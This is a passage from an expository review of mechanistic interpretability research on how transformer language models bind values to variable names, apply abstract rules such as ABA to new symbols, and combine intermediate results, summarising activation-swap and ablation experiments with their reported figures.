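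The network also has to record that the 8 on the second line now belongs to q. At the last token of each line, Wu and colleagues found 10 directions that carry the number and 26 that carry the name on the left of the equals sign. Swapping the number directions changed the output as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping the name directions did so 87% of the time. The vector at the end of the second line is therefore something like a table entry with the name q and the value 8. This closely resembles Gallistel and King's stored symbol, which has an address and the information stored there.

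Each variable's value seems to stay on its own line until a later line or the query uses it, with no sign of a complete table in one place. Linear probes at the ends of lines recovered at most 31% of the values of assigned variables, and they recovered the complete set less than 9% of the time.

The mechanism worked for combinations of names and numbers that Wu and colleagues left out of training. It also remained accurate on chains of up to 13 steps, as long as the answer was not on the first two lines. This is surprising, because a 12-layer network that follows one link per layer can't follow 13. But if those programs had 16 assignments, as in training, a chain of 13 left at most three other lines, so there were few wrong numbers to choose from. The swaps also could not trace the number past the second assignment in four-step programs, so these heads explain short chains better than long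 ones.

### Lookbacks

Language models also use pointers that don't contain the value they point to. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tests models on short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what one character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character couldn't have seen it filled. The paper mainly analyses the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was right more than 90% of the time.

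In a mechanism called a lookback, the model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, the address, sits next to information that the model may need later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the position where the model will use the payload. An attention head there computes a query from the pointer and a key from the address. Because the query matches the key, the head copies the payload to that position.

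Answering a question about Carla's cup takes two lookbacks:

1. While processing the story, the model marks Carla as the second character and the cup as the second object. It copies both marks to the position of "coffee", which also has a mark of its own as the second drink.
2. The question brings the marks for Carla and the cup to the last position. They match the copies at "coffee", and attention retrieves the mark "second drink", but not yet the word.
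3. That mark now acts as a pointer. Attention uses it to find "coffee" again and copies the word itself.

To test the last step, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and the cup contains tea. They copied the vector at the last position from the model's run on this story into its run on the original. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but not the right answer to either one. A pointer to the first drink can explain that result, but a copied word can't. An output of 7 in the earlier test with two programs would likewise have been evidence for a pointer.

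The question comes after the story, so the mask in the attention formula prevents the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" from depending on it. The model therefore has to store the drinks in a form that can be used to answer several questions, much as Millikan's umbrella belief serves several purposes, and this makes the vectors more than signals.

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model seems to use a third lookback to connect Bob with what Carla did. Prakash and colleagues couldn't determine exactly what information this lookback retrieves, because their stories have only two characters. For the same reason, the marks they found only have to distinguish first from second, which is much easier than keeping track of twenty items by their order.

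### Three ways to find the same item

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that language models look up items in longer lists in three ways at once. They distinguished the three ways by swapping the vector at the last position between texts like the following, which say what each person loves.

| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
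| Pair 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Pair 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Pair 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

After the swap, each mechanism leads to a different answer:

- The positional mechanism carries the place of the pair in the list. Ann is in the second pair of the second text, so the model answers "jam", from the second pair of the original.
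- The lexical mechanism carries the name in the question. It finds the item that goes with Ann in the original, which is "ale".
- The reflexive mechanism carries a pointer to the answer itself. It leads to "pie", wherever "pie" is in the original.

The mask makes the reflexive mechanism necessary for some questions, such as "Who loves tea?" The vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, which comes later, so a search for "tea" would find no match there. Instead, the model copies a reference to "Tim" forward to "tea". When "tea" appears in the question, the model retrieves that reference from the earlier "tea" and uses it to get back to "Tim".

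An answer of "pie" could also mean that the swap had copied the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which doesn't occur in the original text. Swapping at the same layer no longer produced the second text's answer, but swapping one layer later did. At the earlier layer, then, the vector held something that the model could use only if the item appeared in the original text.

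They also blocked particular attention links. For questions that rely on the reflexive mechanism, accuracy fell to 6% when the word in the question couldn't attend to its earlier occurrence and the token after it in layers 8 to 12. For questions that rely on the lexical mechanism, accuracy was still 90% when the word in the question couldn't attend to any of the listed items. This makes sense, because a lexical search needs only the word itself.

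### How position fails in long lists

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 groups. Most tasks had three items in each group, such as a person, a style of music and an instrument.

The positional mechanism dominates at the beginning and end of a list. In the middle of a 20-group list, the model's answer matched that mechanism's prediction only about 20% of the time, and many other answers came from nearby groups. The reflexive and lexical mechanisms matter most there. The model relies mainly on the reflexive mechanism if the answer comes first in its group, on the lexical one if it comes last, and on both if it is in between.

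Their model of how the mechanisms combine gives the item in group i the score

$$Y_i=w_{\mathrm{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\mathrm{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\mathrm{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out. The first term is a bell curve, so position also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. Its width $\sigma$ is greater in the middle of the list. The other two terms each raise the score of just one group, by an amount that depends on where the group is.

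Suppose the right answer is in the tenth group, and position gives it a score of 2 and each of its two neighbours a score of 1.8. If we ignore the other groups, a softmax gives the right answer a probability of 38% and each neighbour 31%. If the lexical mechanism adds 3 to the right answer's score, its probability rises to 92%. If it adds only 1, the probability rises to 62%, and each neighbour still has 19%.

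The next table shows how well versions of this formula matched the output probabilities of a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

| Version | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
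| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

A prediction based on exact position alone scores slightly worse than treating every group as equally likely, because it assigns all the probability to one group. But these scores come from runs in which the swap made the mechanisms point to different groups. In an ordinary run, they should all point to the same one. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position point to the same group as whichever of the other two mechanisms mattered most, the model consistently gave the answer from that group.

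Irrelevant text between the groups weakens the lexical mechanism and blurs position further. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained about the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may help explain why language models tend to miss information in the middle of long texts.

### Training on images

How much a model relies on position seems to depend on its training. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on lists of coloured shapes. For instance, given that the circle is red and that the circle goes with item A, the network had to output the item that goes with red. It learned to do this perfectly for lists of up to eight shapes but averaged 37% accuracy on longer ones.

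Swaps like those above showed that this network relied almost entirely on position. It found where "red" was in the list of colours and shapes, separately found where the item's shape was in the same list, and matched the two positions, without ever storing "red" with "circle".

Buzeta and colleagues then continued training with pictures of the shapes instead of descriptions, and later brought text back. A shape can be anywhere in a picture, so its location doesn't help the network find the right item. Average accuracy on longer text lists rose to 70%, and the network now mainly used symbolic binding, their name for the lexical mechanism. It copied the colour to the shape's position and, in some training runs, then copied it from there to the matching item.

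Pictures also take up more positions than short lists do, which might have helped by itself. To check this, they trained the text-only network with filler between the pairs, and it reached 58%. But according to their description of the training, the networks that learned from pictures had already been through this filler stage. Those networks also had extra training in matching colours with shapes, which could encourage symbolic binding without pictures. The experiment shows that further training can move a network from positional to symbolic binding, but not how much of the change is due to images.

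Evidence from released models supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Buzeta and colleagues compared three generations of Qwen language models with their vision-language versions. In each generation, the ratio of symbolic to positional binding was higher in the vision-language version. It rose from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen 3, but only from 1.22 to 1.28 in Qwen 2.5. The ratio was already above 1 in every text-only version, so images strengthened a mechanism these models had learned from text.

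### A separate subspace for variable names?

To look up a value by its variable's name, a model needs a representation of the name that stays the same in different contexts. Zhao and Du (2026) report in *Syntax vs. Semantics* that a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters represents variable names this way in a low-dimensional subspace. They generated 1,000 random programs with 26 variables and recorded the model's vectors wherever a variable occurred. They picked the 30 dimensions that best predicted the variable's letter and plotted them in two dimensions. Each letter formed its own cluster, regardless of the surrounding code.

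This doesn't show that the model binds values through the subspace. The residual stream at every "v" starts with the same vector for the token "v", and Zhao and Du chose dimensions for how well they separate the letters. We would therefore expect separate clusters even from a model that never linked v to a value. They also didn't swap anything within the subspace. The name directions that Wu and colleagues found are better evidence because they carry the name q at the token "b" and swapping them changed the output.

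Zhao and Du did test attention heads causally. They removed a variable name from real code and asked models to restore it. Disabling the eight heads that attended most strongly from a variable's use to its definition reduced a Qwen model's accuracy on Python from 89.0% to 85.3%, while disabling eight random heads reduced it to 88.2%. The chosen heads matter, but the model restored most names without them. Other heads may have compensated, or the model may often have inferred the name from the surrounding code.

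### Pointers, names and places

A mechanism can rely on position and still treat all contents alike. The positional mechanism can carry "second pair" and retrieve whatever is there, so it works as a pointer. The lookback pointers for first and second drinks work the same way. The first-line shortcut also uses position, but it doesn't depend on which variable the query asks about, so it doesn't look anything up.

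The lexical mechanism is the closest to the way a program looks up a variable. The information it carries depends on the name in the question, but the search can still work the same way for every name. Similar results across ten tasks suggest that the search does work this way, although those tasks used familiar words. A stricter test would use names the model had never seen.

The reflexive mechanism is harder to classify. A pointer should still work after the value it leads to changes, as an address in a computer does. The reflexive pointer doesn't, because a pointer to "pie" finds nothing once "cod" has replaced "pie". It is more like an instruction to find "pie" than a record of where the answer is, and it already identifies the answer before the model retrieves it.

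Language models therefore do bind values to names, but inexactly. The mechanism that depends least on the items themselves becomes imprecise in the middle of a long list, where the model has to rely on the identities of particular words to correct it.

### What errors to expect

If a model uses a mixture of the three mechanisms, its wrong answers should tend to come from groups near the right one, especially in the middle of long lists and in texts with a lot of irrelevant material. We wouldn't expect this pattern from an exact lookup that fails. Reusing a name should also cause errors. If a program contains `a = 5` and later `a = 9`, a search for `a` matches both lines, and only information about order can show which value is current. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used each item only once per list, so their results don't test the effect of reusing names.

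They did see answers cluster around the expected position, but only after swaps. Models also make ordinary errors. On one of the text-only retrieval tasks that Buzeta and colleagues used, Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters was right 62.6% of the time and its vision-language version 76.0%. On a simpler task, which asked where a person lives, the vision-language version was still right about 98% of the time with 400 people in the list.

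Those averages don't show whether the wrong answers came from neighbouring entries. They also come from fairly small models released in 2025, so they are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. The prediction is easy to check without looking inside a model, by giving it a long list, asking about every entry, and counting how many places each wrong answer is from the right one.

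## Abstract rules applied to new symbols

Demonstrating a rule with some symbols and asking a model to apply it to others is a stricter test than asking it to look up familiar words. The new symbols can't be entirely unknown to the network, because it needs a learned vector for every token it reads. But researchers can choose tokens that the network has rarely or never seen used with that rule, or change what the tokens mean from one text to the next.

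### Induction heads

The simplest rule of this kind is that after A B ... A, the next token is B. Attention heads that apply it are called induction heads. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. It takes two heads in different layers to predict "Sally":

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The vector at "Sally" then also records that the previous token was "Aunt".
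2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches positions whose previous token was "Aunt". The key at "Sally" fits, so the head copies "Sally" to the current position and makes it a more likely continuation.

Induction heads apply the same steps to any pair of tokens, so their operation is non-content-specific in Shea's sense. Researchers can find these heads by giving a model a string of random tokens twice and checking which heads attend from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. The heads appear suddenly during training, as the model's errors drop sharply.

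An induction head can only repeat what has already followed a token. If "Aunt" hasn't occurred before, its query has nothing to match.

### Three stages for ABA

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task that ordinary induction can't solve:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The rule is ABA, so the answer is "ks". Under ABB, it would be "ixe". An ordinary induction head would attend to the tokens that followed earlier separators, and "ks" never followed one. Psychologists have tested seven-month-old infants on the same kind of rule, and some took the results as evidence for symbols in the human mind.

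The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was right 95% of the time after two examples. According to Yang and colleagues, it gets to the answer in three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third token of each example with the first two. The head attends to the token that matches and copies its place in the example, largely leaving out which token it is. The second "iac" thus gets a mark that means roughly "A".
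2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to the third tokens of the earlier examples, collect their marks, and predict that the next item is also an A.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads use "A" as a pointer to the first token of the unfinished line and copy "ks" to the output.

### Changing the rule inside the model

To test the first two stages, Yang and colleagues made a second prompt from the same tokens but with the rule ABB:

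```
ilege ^ iac ^ iac
yi ^ ptest ^ ptest
ixe ^ ks ^
```

The answer to this prompt is also "ks", and each example has the same third token as in the first prompt. The researchers then copied the outputs of attention heads from the run on this prompt into the run on the first. If the heads carry particular tokens, the answer should stay "ks". If they carry the rule, the model should apply ABB to the first prompt and shift towards "ixe", which isn't the correct answer to either prompt.

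They measured how far it moved using logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. If $\ell$ is a logit in the ordinary run and $\ell^*$ the same logit after the swap, the effect is

$$s=(\ell^*_{\text{ixe}}-\ell^*_{\text{ks}})-(\ell_{\text{ixe}}-\ell_{\text{ks}})$$

An effect of 1 multiplies the odds of "ixe" against "ks" by about 2.7. The strongest abstraction heads each had an effect of around 0.5, and the strongest symbolic induction heads each had an effect of around 1. The abstraction heads were in early layers and acted at the third token of each example, while the induction heads were in middle layers and acted at the end of the prompt. For the third stage, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the last two tokens. This test identified a different set of heads in later layers.

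They also disabled heads in order of their effect. For each of the three types, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they chose heads at random, they had to disable almost every head in the model to get the same result.

Across heads, symbolic induction scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with induction scores, but 0.86 with scores for producing function vectors. The symbolic induction heads were therefore not simply induction heads, and for these rules a function vector seems to be the model's prediction of which variable comes next.

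Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 12 more models. All the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models were nearly perfect after ten examples and had heads of all three types. The four GPT-2 models, which are older and smaller, did poorly and had very few abstraction heads.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) found the same three stages in three small models and measured their effect on accuracy. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters answered 17% of ABA prompts correctly with one example and 99% with ten. The heads involved were mostly the same in both cases, but the effect of the strongest symbolic induction head on ABB prompts grew from 0.9 to 7.4.

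Wessel then gave the model an unfinished line with no examples, such as "ks ^ ixe ^". The model followed the ABA pattern, repeating the first token, 1% of the time. Copying in the outputs of 16 of its 208 heads from a run with ten ABA examples raised this to 56%. Copying them from a run with ABB examples made the model repeat the second token 73% of the time. Copying the outputs of random heads had almost no effect.

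Adding a function vector to the same bare prompt worked even better, giving 86% for ABA. Disabling the retrieval heads cut this to 13%, so the vector supplies the rule, but those heads are needed to turn the rule into a token. But Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25, so the result is stronger evidence of what the retrieval heads can respond to than of what they normally receive.

### Variables or slots?

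The "A" that these heads carry may mean only "first slot". The model could be identifying which slot of each example the third token repeats, then copying whatever is in that slot of the last line.

The experiments do show that the heads pass along more than particular tokens. Yang and colleagues trained a decoder to tell ABA from ABB using the heads' outputs for one set of tokens, and it was over 98% accurate on a completely different set. Wessel copied the outputs of symbolic induction heads between prompts that had no tokens in common. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this raised ABA accuracy with one example from 60% to 83%, the same gain as copying between prompts with shared tokens. It had about 69% of the shared-token effect in the Gemma model and about 52% in a Qwen model. The information these heads carry is therefore independent of the tokens in Llama, as far as this test can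 show, but only partly so in the other two.

They don't separate variables from slots, because A is always first and B always second. One further analysis favours slots, at least for part of the mechanism. An ordinary induction head finds its target through the preceding token, so a symbolic version might use the preceding variable. To check this, Yang and colleagues used longer rules, such as AABA and ABCB, and compared the heads' queries and keys across positions. The similarities fit a prediction based on place in the example (correlations of 0.63 for queries and 0.73 for keys) much better than one based on the preceding variable (0.33 and 0.29). The heads seem to attend to the same place in earlier examples and retrieve the mark there.

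A model can still copy from a slot in the same way whatever the slot contains, as with the positional lookups in the retrieval experiments. Changing the layout would distinguish a slot from a variable. Suppose the rule is to end with whichever item occurs twice, so that both "x x y" and "y x x" continue with "x". A model with a variable for the repeated item could represent it the same way in both cases, but a model with only slots could not.

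Yang and colleagues also found the three stages in verbal analogies, which can't be solved by copying from the prompt. After "rich : poor" and "fearful : brave", for example, "energetic :" should lead to "idle", which isn't in the prompt. But the heads that mattered for these analogies overlapped little with those for the other tasks. The models seem to use a similar sequence of stages for different kinds of rule, rather than a single circuit for all of them.

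### A circuit that remaps positions

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, traced a complete example of rule-following by position. They trained a small transformer on puzzles like this one:

```
A = red    B = blue    D = pink
B S D = pink blue pink
A S B = ?
```

The second line shows that S takes the items on either side of it and gives the right one, the left one, then the right one again, so the answer is "blue red blue". All the letters change meaning from puzzle to puzzle, including which ones are functions. The network correctly solved 94% of 2,000 puzzles with new combinations of definitions.

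It uses attention to replace colours with positions and then positions with colours:

1. In the example, "pink" attends to D and takes on D's position, third. "Blue" takes on B's position, first. The example now contains the pattern third, first, third.
2. In the question, A is first and B is third. The network passes these positions to the colours that A and B stand for, so red is marked as first and blue as third.
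3. To write each word of the answer, one head reads the next position in the pattern, and another finds the colour with that mark and copies it.

If this is right, swapping the position information for A and B should swap the colours. Tang and colleagues made this swap just before the information reached the last head, changing nothing else, and the head's attention moved from the correct colour to the other one. Random changes to the positions had no such systematic effect. The network's accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, because other heads do the same job in parallel.

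Two arguments and answers of two to five words allow at most 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 60 patterns, so the network had probably seen all of them in training and could have learned a separate response to each. Tang and colleagues found evidence against this. Using linear probes, they could not decode a puzzle's function from any of the network's states, and the circuit they found reads the pattern from the example each time.

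The circuit handles any assignment of colours to letters, but it depends heavily on layout. When the researchers wrote "S A B" instead of "A S B", accuracy dropped to chance. A person who understood S as a function would adjust almost immediately. The researchers also trained a larger network on functions with up to five arguments, and it had a similar circuit, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run.

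### Letters that change their meaning

Algebra makes it harder to rely on a fixed layout. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) trained a four-layer transformer on products from finite groups. A group, such as the hours on a clock with addition, is a set of elements with an operation for combining them that obeys certain laws. Each text contained up to 200 facts such as "qr = p", in random order and often from several groups. The researchers reassigned the 16 letters to elements for every text, so q might be 1 o'clock in one text and 7 o'clock in the next, and the network couldn't store a fixed meaning for q in the letter's learned vector.

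On a clock with three hours, p could stand for 0, q for 1 and r for 2. To complete "qr =", the network might copy the answer from the same fact earlier in the text, or from "rq = p", which works if order doesn't matter. If neither is there, it can use elimination, as in a sudoku. Combining q with different elements always gives different results, so if the text contains "qq = r" and "qp = q", only p is left. To complete "pr =", it can use "pq = q", which shows that p leaves other elements unchanged, so the answer is r.

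Todd and colleagues built a test set for each method, leaving out questions that the network could answer by simpler copying.

| What the text allows | Accuracy with 50 facts | Accuracy with 100 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the same fact | 100% | 100% |
| Copying the fact in reverse order | 98% | 99% |
| Recognising the element that changes nothing | 99% | 100% |
| Eliminating the other elements | 97% | 92% |
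| Chaining several facts together | 60.2% | 56.5% |

One head in the last layer does most of the copying. When the researchers transferred its output from a text with the relevant fact to one without it, the probability of the right answer rose by 91 percentage points on average, while no other head raised it by more than 8 points. The head also copies mistakes. If a text contains both a true and a false version of a fact, the head promotes both answers.

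For "pr =", one head promotes both p and r, and the copying head suppresses p, which leaves r. For elimination, the network appears to keep one set of letters that belong to the same group and another set that it has ruled out. Todd and colleagues found 16 directions for the first set, and swapping them between texts changed the answer as predicted 99.8% of the time. They trained these directions to make the swap work, the same procedure that gave Sutter and colleagues misleading results. But probes could also read from these directions which letters were in the group, which makes the interpretation more credible.

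The network was nearly perfect on eight-element groups it had never seen in training. It did worse overall on quasigroups, where elimination still works but some of the other group laws may fail, though it kept some of its ability to eliminate. Its accuracy collapsed on magmas, as expected, because a magma's operation can be anything and the known products therefore imply nothing about the missing one.

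These results are hard to explain by memorised meanings or fixed positions in the text, because the relevant facts can appear anywhere. They don't show that the network could handle a new letter, because it had seen all 16 in training. Its low score for chaining facts suggests that it had only partly learned to use one product to work out another.

### A program compiled into a transformer

Researchers can also study what a transformer could do by setting its weights directly instead of training it. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presents a programming language for symbolic rules and a compiler that turns its programs into a transformer's weights.

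The language is a production system, a classic design in symbolic AI. Each rule has a condition and an action, and when the variables in memory satisfy the condition, the action writes new values into them. The parts of a program correspond to parts of the network as follows:

| Program | Transformer |
|---|---|
| Variable | A group of directions in the residual stream |
| Value of the variable | The vector's component in those directions |
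| Rule | A layer |
| Condition of the rule | A match between a query and a key |
| Action of the rule | The value vector that attention copies |

The main task is filling in templates. Given one example that turns "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)", the network has to rearrange a sentence about a dog and a cat in the same way. Variables at each token record which part of the template that token belongs to. A query can then retrieve the next token in that part, whatever the token is. The method also works for random strings, where knowledge of English doesn't help.

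Smolensky and colleagues proved that the language can express any computable function. This goes against the idea that such networks are unsuited in principle to manipulating symbols, although the proof concerns a modified transformer. This transformer has no feed-forward networks, and its attention selects exactly one position instead of blending several, so the blurring of neighbouring positions that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in language models can't occur in it.

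They stress that they have shown what such a network can compute, not what it can learn. A compiler set these weights, and training might never produce them. If a trained model did work this way, its layers would contain recognisable conditions and actions that interpretability researchers could look for.

### When training finds a general rule

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on the rules ABA and ABB. To test for a general representation of the rule, they averaged a network's states at the third token over many ABA prompts, did the same for ABB, and added the difference to the states for a new prompt. The flip rate is how often this made the network follow the other rule. Since the difference is an average over many tokens, a high flip rate suggests that the network represents the rule separately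 from the tokens.

The flip rate rose with the variety of the training data. It was close to zero with 200 training examples and reached 100% with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it was 5% for networks trained on two rules and 95% for networks trained on ten.

In another experiment, Li and Webb tied some tokens to one role during training, so that each appeared only as an A or only as a B. If every token is tied, a network can tell which rule applies by recognising the third token, without comparing it to the others. The flip rate fell from 98% with no tied tokens to almost zero when all were tied, yet accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near its maximum. When they reversed the roles, networks trained on 100 tied tokens failed. Networks with much larger vocabularies passed, presumably because it is harder to memorise every token's role when there are thousands.

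So a network can learn a rule that holds only near its training data, and ordinary accuracy won't reveal this. With more training, a network can also develop a general representation of the rule. Networks with small vocabularies first solved the task without one, but their flip rate rose sharply long after their accuracy had levelled off.

Attention was not necessary. A plain feed-forward network that received all the tokens at once also reached a flip rate of 100%, though it took about twice as long as a transformer to learn the task. The test is less precise for this network because it has no separate state for the third token, so the researchers had to change its whole hidden state. They also don't know how it applies the rule. Even their transformers reproduced only the first of the three stages found in language models. The transformers gradually rotated the vector at the last position,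 in a way that depended on the rule, until the right token lay in the directions that determine the output, rather than predicting a variable and looking up its token.

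## Combining intermediate results

Some questions require using the result of one step as the input to another. To find the capital of the state containing Dallas, one first finds that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The second step doesn't depend on how the first one arrived at Texas, so it would also work for the state containing the Alamo.

A language model could also get to "Austin" without thinking of Texas at all, if its training data often mentioned Dallas and Austin together.

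### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses circuit tracing to find the features that led Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features then together promote "Austin".

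The graph describes a more interpretable stand-in for the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made Claude continue with something other than a capital.

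They then replaced the intermediate result, Texas, with California. To find the features that stood for California, they ran Claude on the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". Back in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said "Dallas", so the later step must have used the substituted state. Some substitutes that weren't U.S. states also worked, but their features had to be activated more strongly. The later step may therefore be better suited to states than to places in general.

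The graph also contains a shortcut from the Dallas features directly to the features that promote "Austin". Claude seems to use both routes at once, and for this prompt both lead to "Austin". The example doesn't show how often models take two steps, because the method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes.

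### Swapping many intermediate results

In July 2026, Anthropic published a larger set of swaps in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated the direction in the residual stream that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to output that token at that point or later. They could then look for words that the model represented internally but did not output, and swap the representation of one such word for that of another.

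Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The direction for "spider" is active in its middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 two-step prompts, with substitutes chosen at random from the right category, such swaps produced the answer that matched the substitute 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

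The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would just change the answer directly. The researchers therefore also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate result worked earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8".

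*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, considers another explanation. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might associate champagne with Frenchness in general, separately work out that it needs a capital, and add the two together to get Paris. The model would then not be using France as an intermediate result. The review considers this unlikely because of the difference in timing. However, it also replicates the experiments on Qwen 3.6, an open 27-billion-parameter model, and finds that for some prompts swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate result, so the timing gives no reason to reject the alternative for those prompts.

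A reusable result should be available to more than one kind of later step. Anthropic's researchers tested this with prompts about France's capital, language and continent. They replaced the model's internal direction for "France" with the one for "China", and the same swap produced the right answer about China each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the directions for number words may be a poor match for how it represents numbers.

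### Working out what the examples have in common

A model sometimes has to infer that there is an intermediate step. The list "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," should continue with Ottawa, because each city is followed by its country's capital, but the text never mentions countries.

Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles like this in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models*, mainly using a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They also made versions that ask for the country's telephone code instead of its capital. They then inserted the output of two neighbouring attention heads from a run on a telephone-code puzzle into a run on a capital puzzle about another country.

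The intervention moved the model's output towards the capital of the country in the telephone-code puzzle, rather than towards the telephone code, as it should have if these heads carried the answer. In one set of these experiments, that capital became the model's first choice more than 40% of the time and was among its top ten at least 73% of the time. Before the intervention, its rank was typically in the hundreds or thousands. The heads therefore seem to carry the country, in a form that a later step can turn into whichever fact the puzzle requires. Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, respond to whether the puzzle requires a capital or a code.

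The effect was much weaker with two examples in the prompt than with twenty. The vectors for different countries were already partly distinct with few examples, so the model seems to identify the country before it identifies the task. A Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters was much less accurate and had only a weak, noisy version of the same mechanism.

An intermediate result can also be a value on a continuous scale, rather than a discrete item like a country. Hong and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on sequences such as "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2,", where the next number is 6 because the second number in each pair is 4 more than the first. Attention in the second layer computes the amount to add, and the feed-forward network after it adds that amount. The vectors for different amounts lie almost exactly along a line, in order of size. Blending the vectors for the smallest and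 largest amounts made the network add an amount in between.

### Feeding a lookup into an addition

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a small transformer to look up variables and add their values, which made it possible to trace how the two operations connect. A typical problem is

```
c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?
```

All sums are modulo 59, meaning that they wrap around like hours on a clock with 59 hours. Here the answer is 36, but a + 19 would be 2, because 61 is 2 more than 59. The network has two layers with one attention head each, and only the second layer has a feed-forward network. It solves the problem as follows:

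1. Attention looks up b much as an induction head would, by matching the b in the question with the b recorded at "17". It then copies both 17 and 19 to the final "=".
2. The feed-forward network receives the combined vectors for 17 and 19 and computes 36.

If the problem is just 17 + 19, attention goes directly to those two numbers, and the second step is the same. The vectors that reached the feed-forward network were nearly identical whether a problem used variables or plain numbers. When Exoo and colleagues gave the feed-forward network the vectors for two numbers without any text, it was right for 99.94% of all pairs. So the network adds the same way in both kinds of problem, using the inputs that the lookup supplies.

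The addition doesn't resemble the method taught in schools. For numbers n and m, the input to each unit in the feed-forward network closely matches a sum of two waves:

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{59}n+\alpha_k\right)+\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{59}m+\beta_k\right)$$

Each unit has a fixed frequency k and fixed offsets α and β. Exoo and colleagues also analyse a simplified network that uses complex numbers and squares this kind of sum. One term of the square is the product of the two waves. Multiplying waves adds their angles, so this term depends only on n + m. Once the network combines all the frequencies, the right answer scores 2, the numbers 2n and 2m each score 1, and all others score 0. For 17 + 19, 36 scores 2, while 34 and 38 each score 1.

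The network learned to add before it learned to look up variables. It mastered problems with plain numbers in the first 5,000 training steps. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, the match between variable names became much sharper, and accuracy on problems with variables jumped. Between steps 14,500 and 16,000, the network learned to handle a variable in a position where it had never appeared during training.

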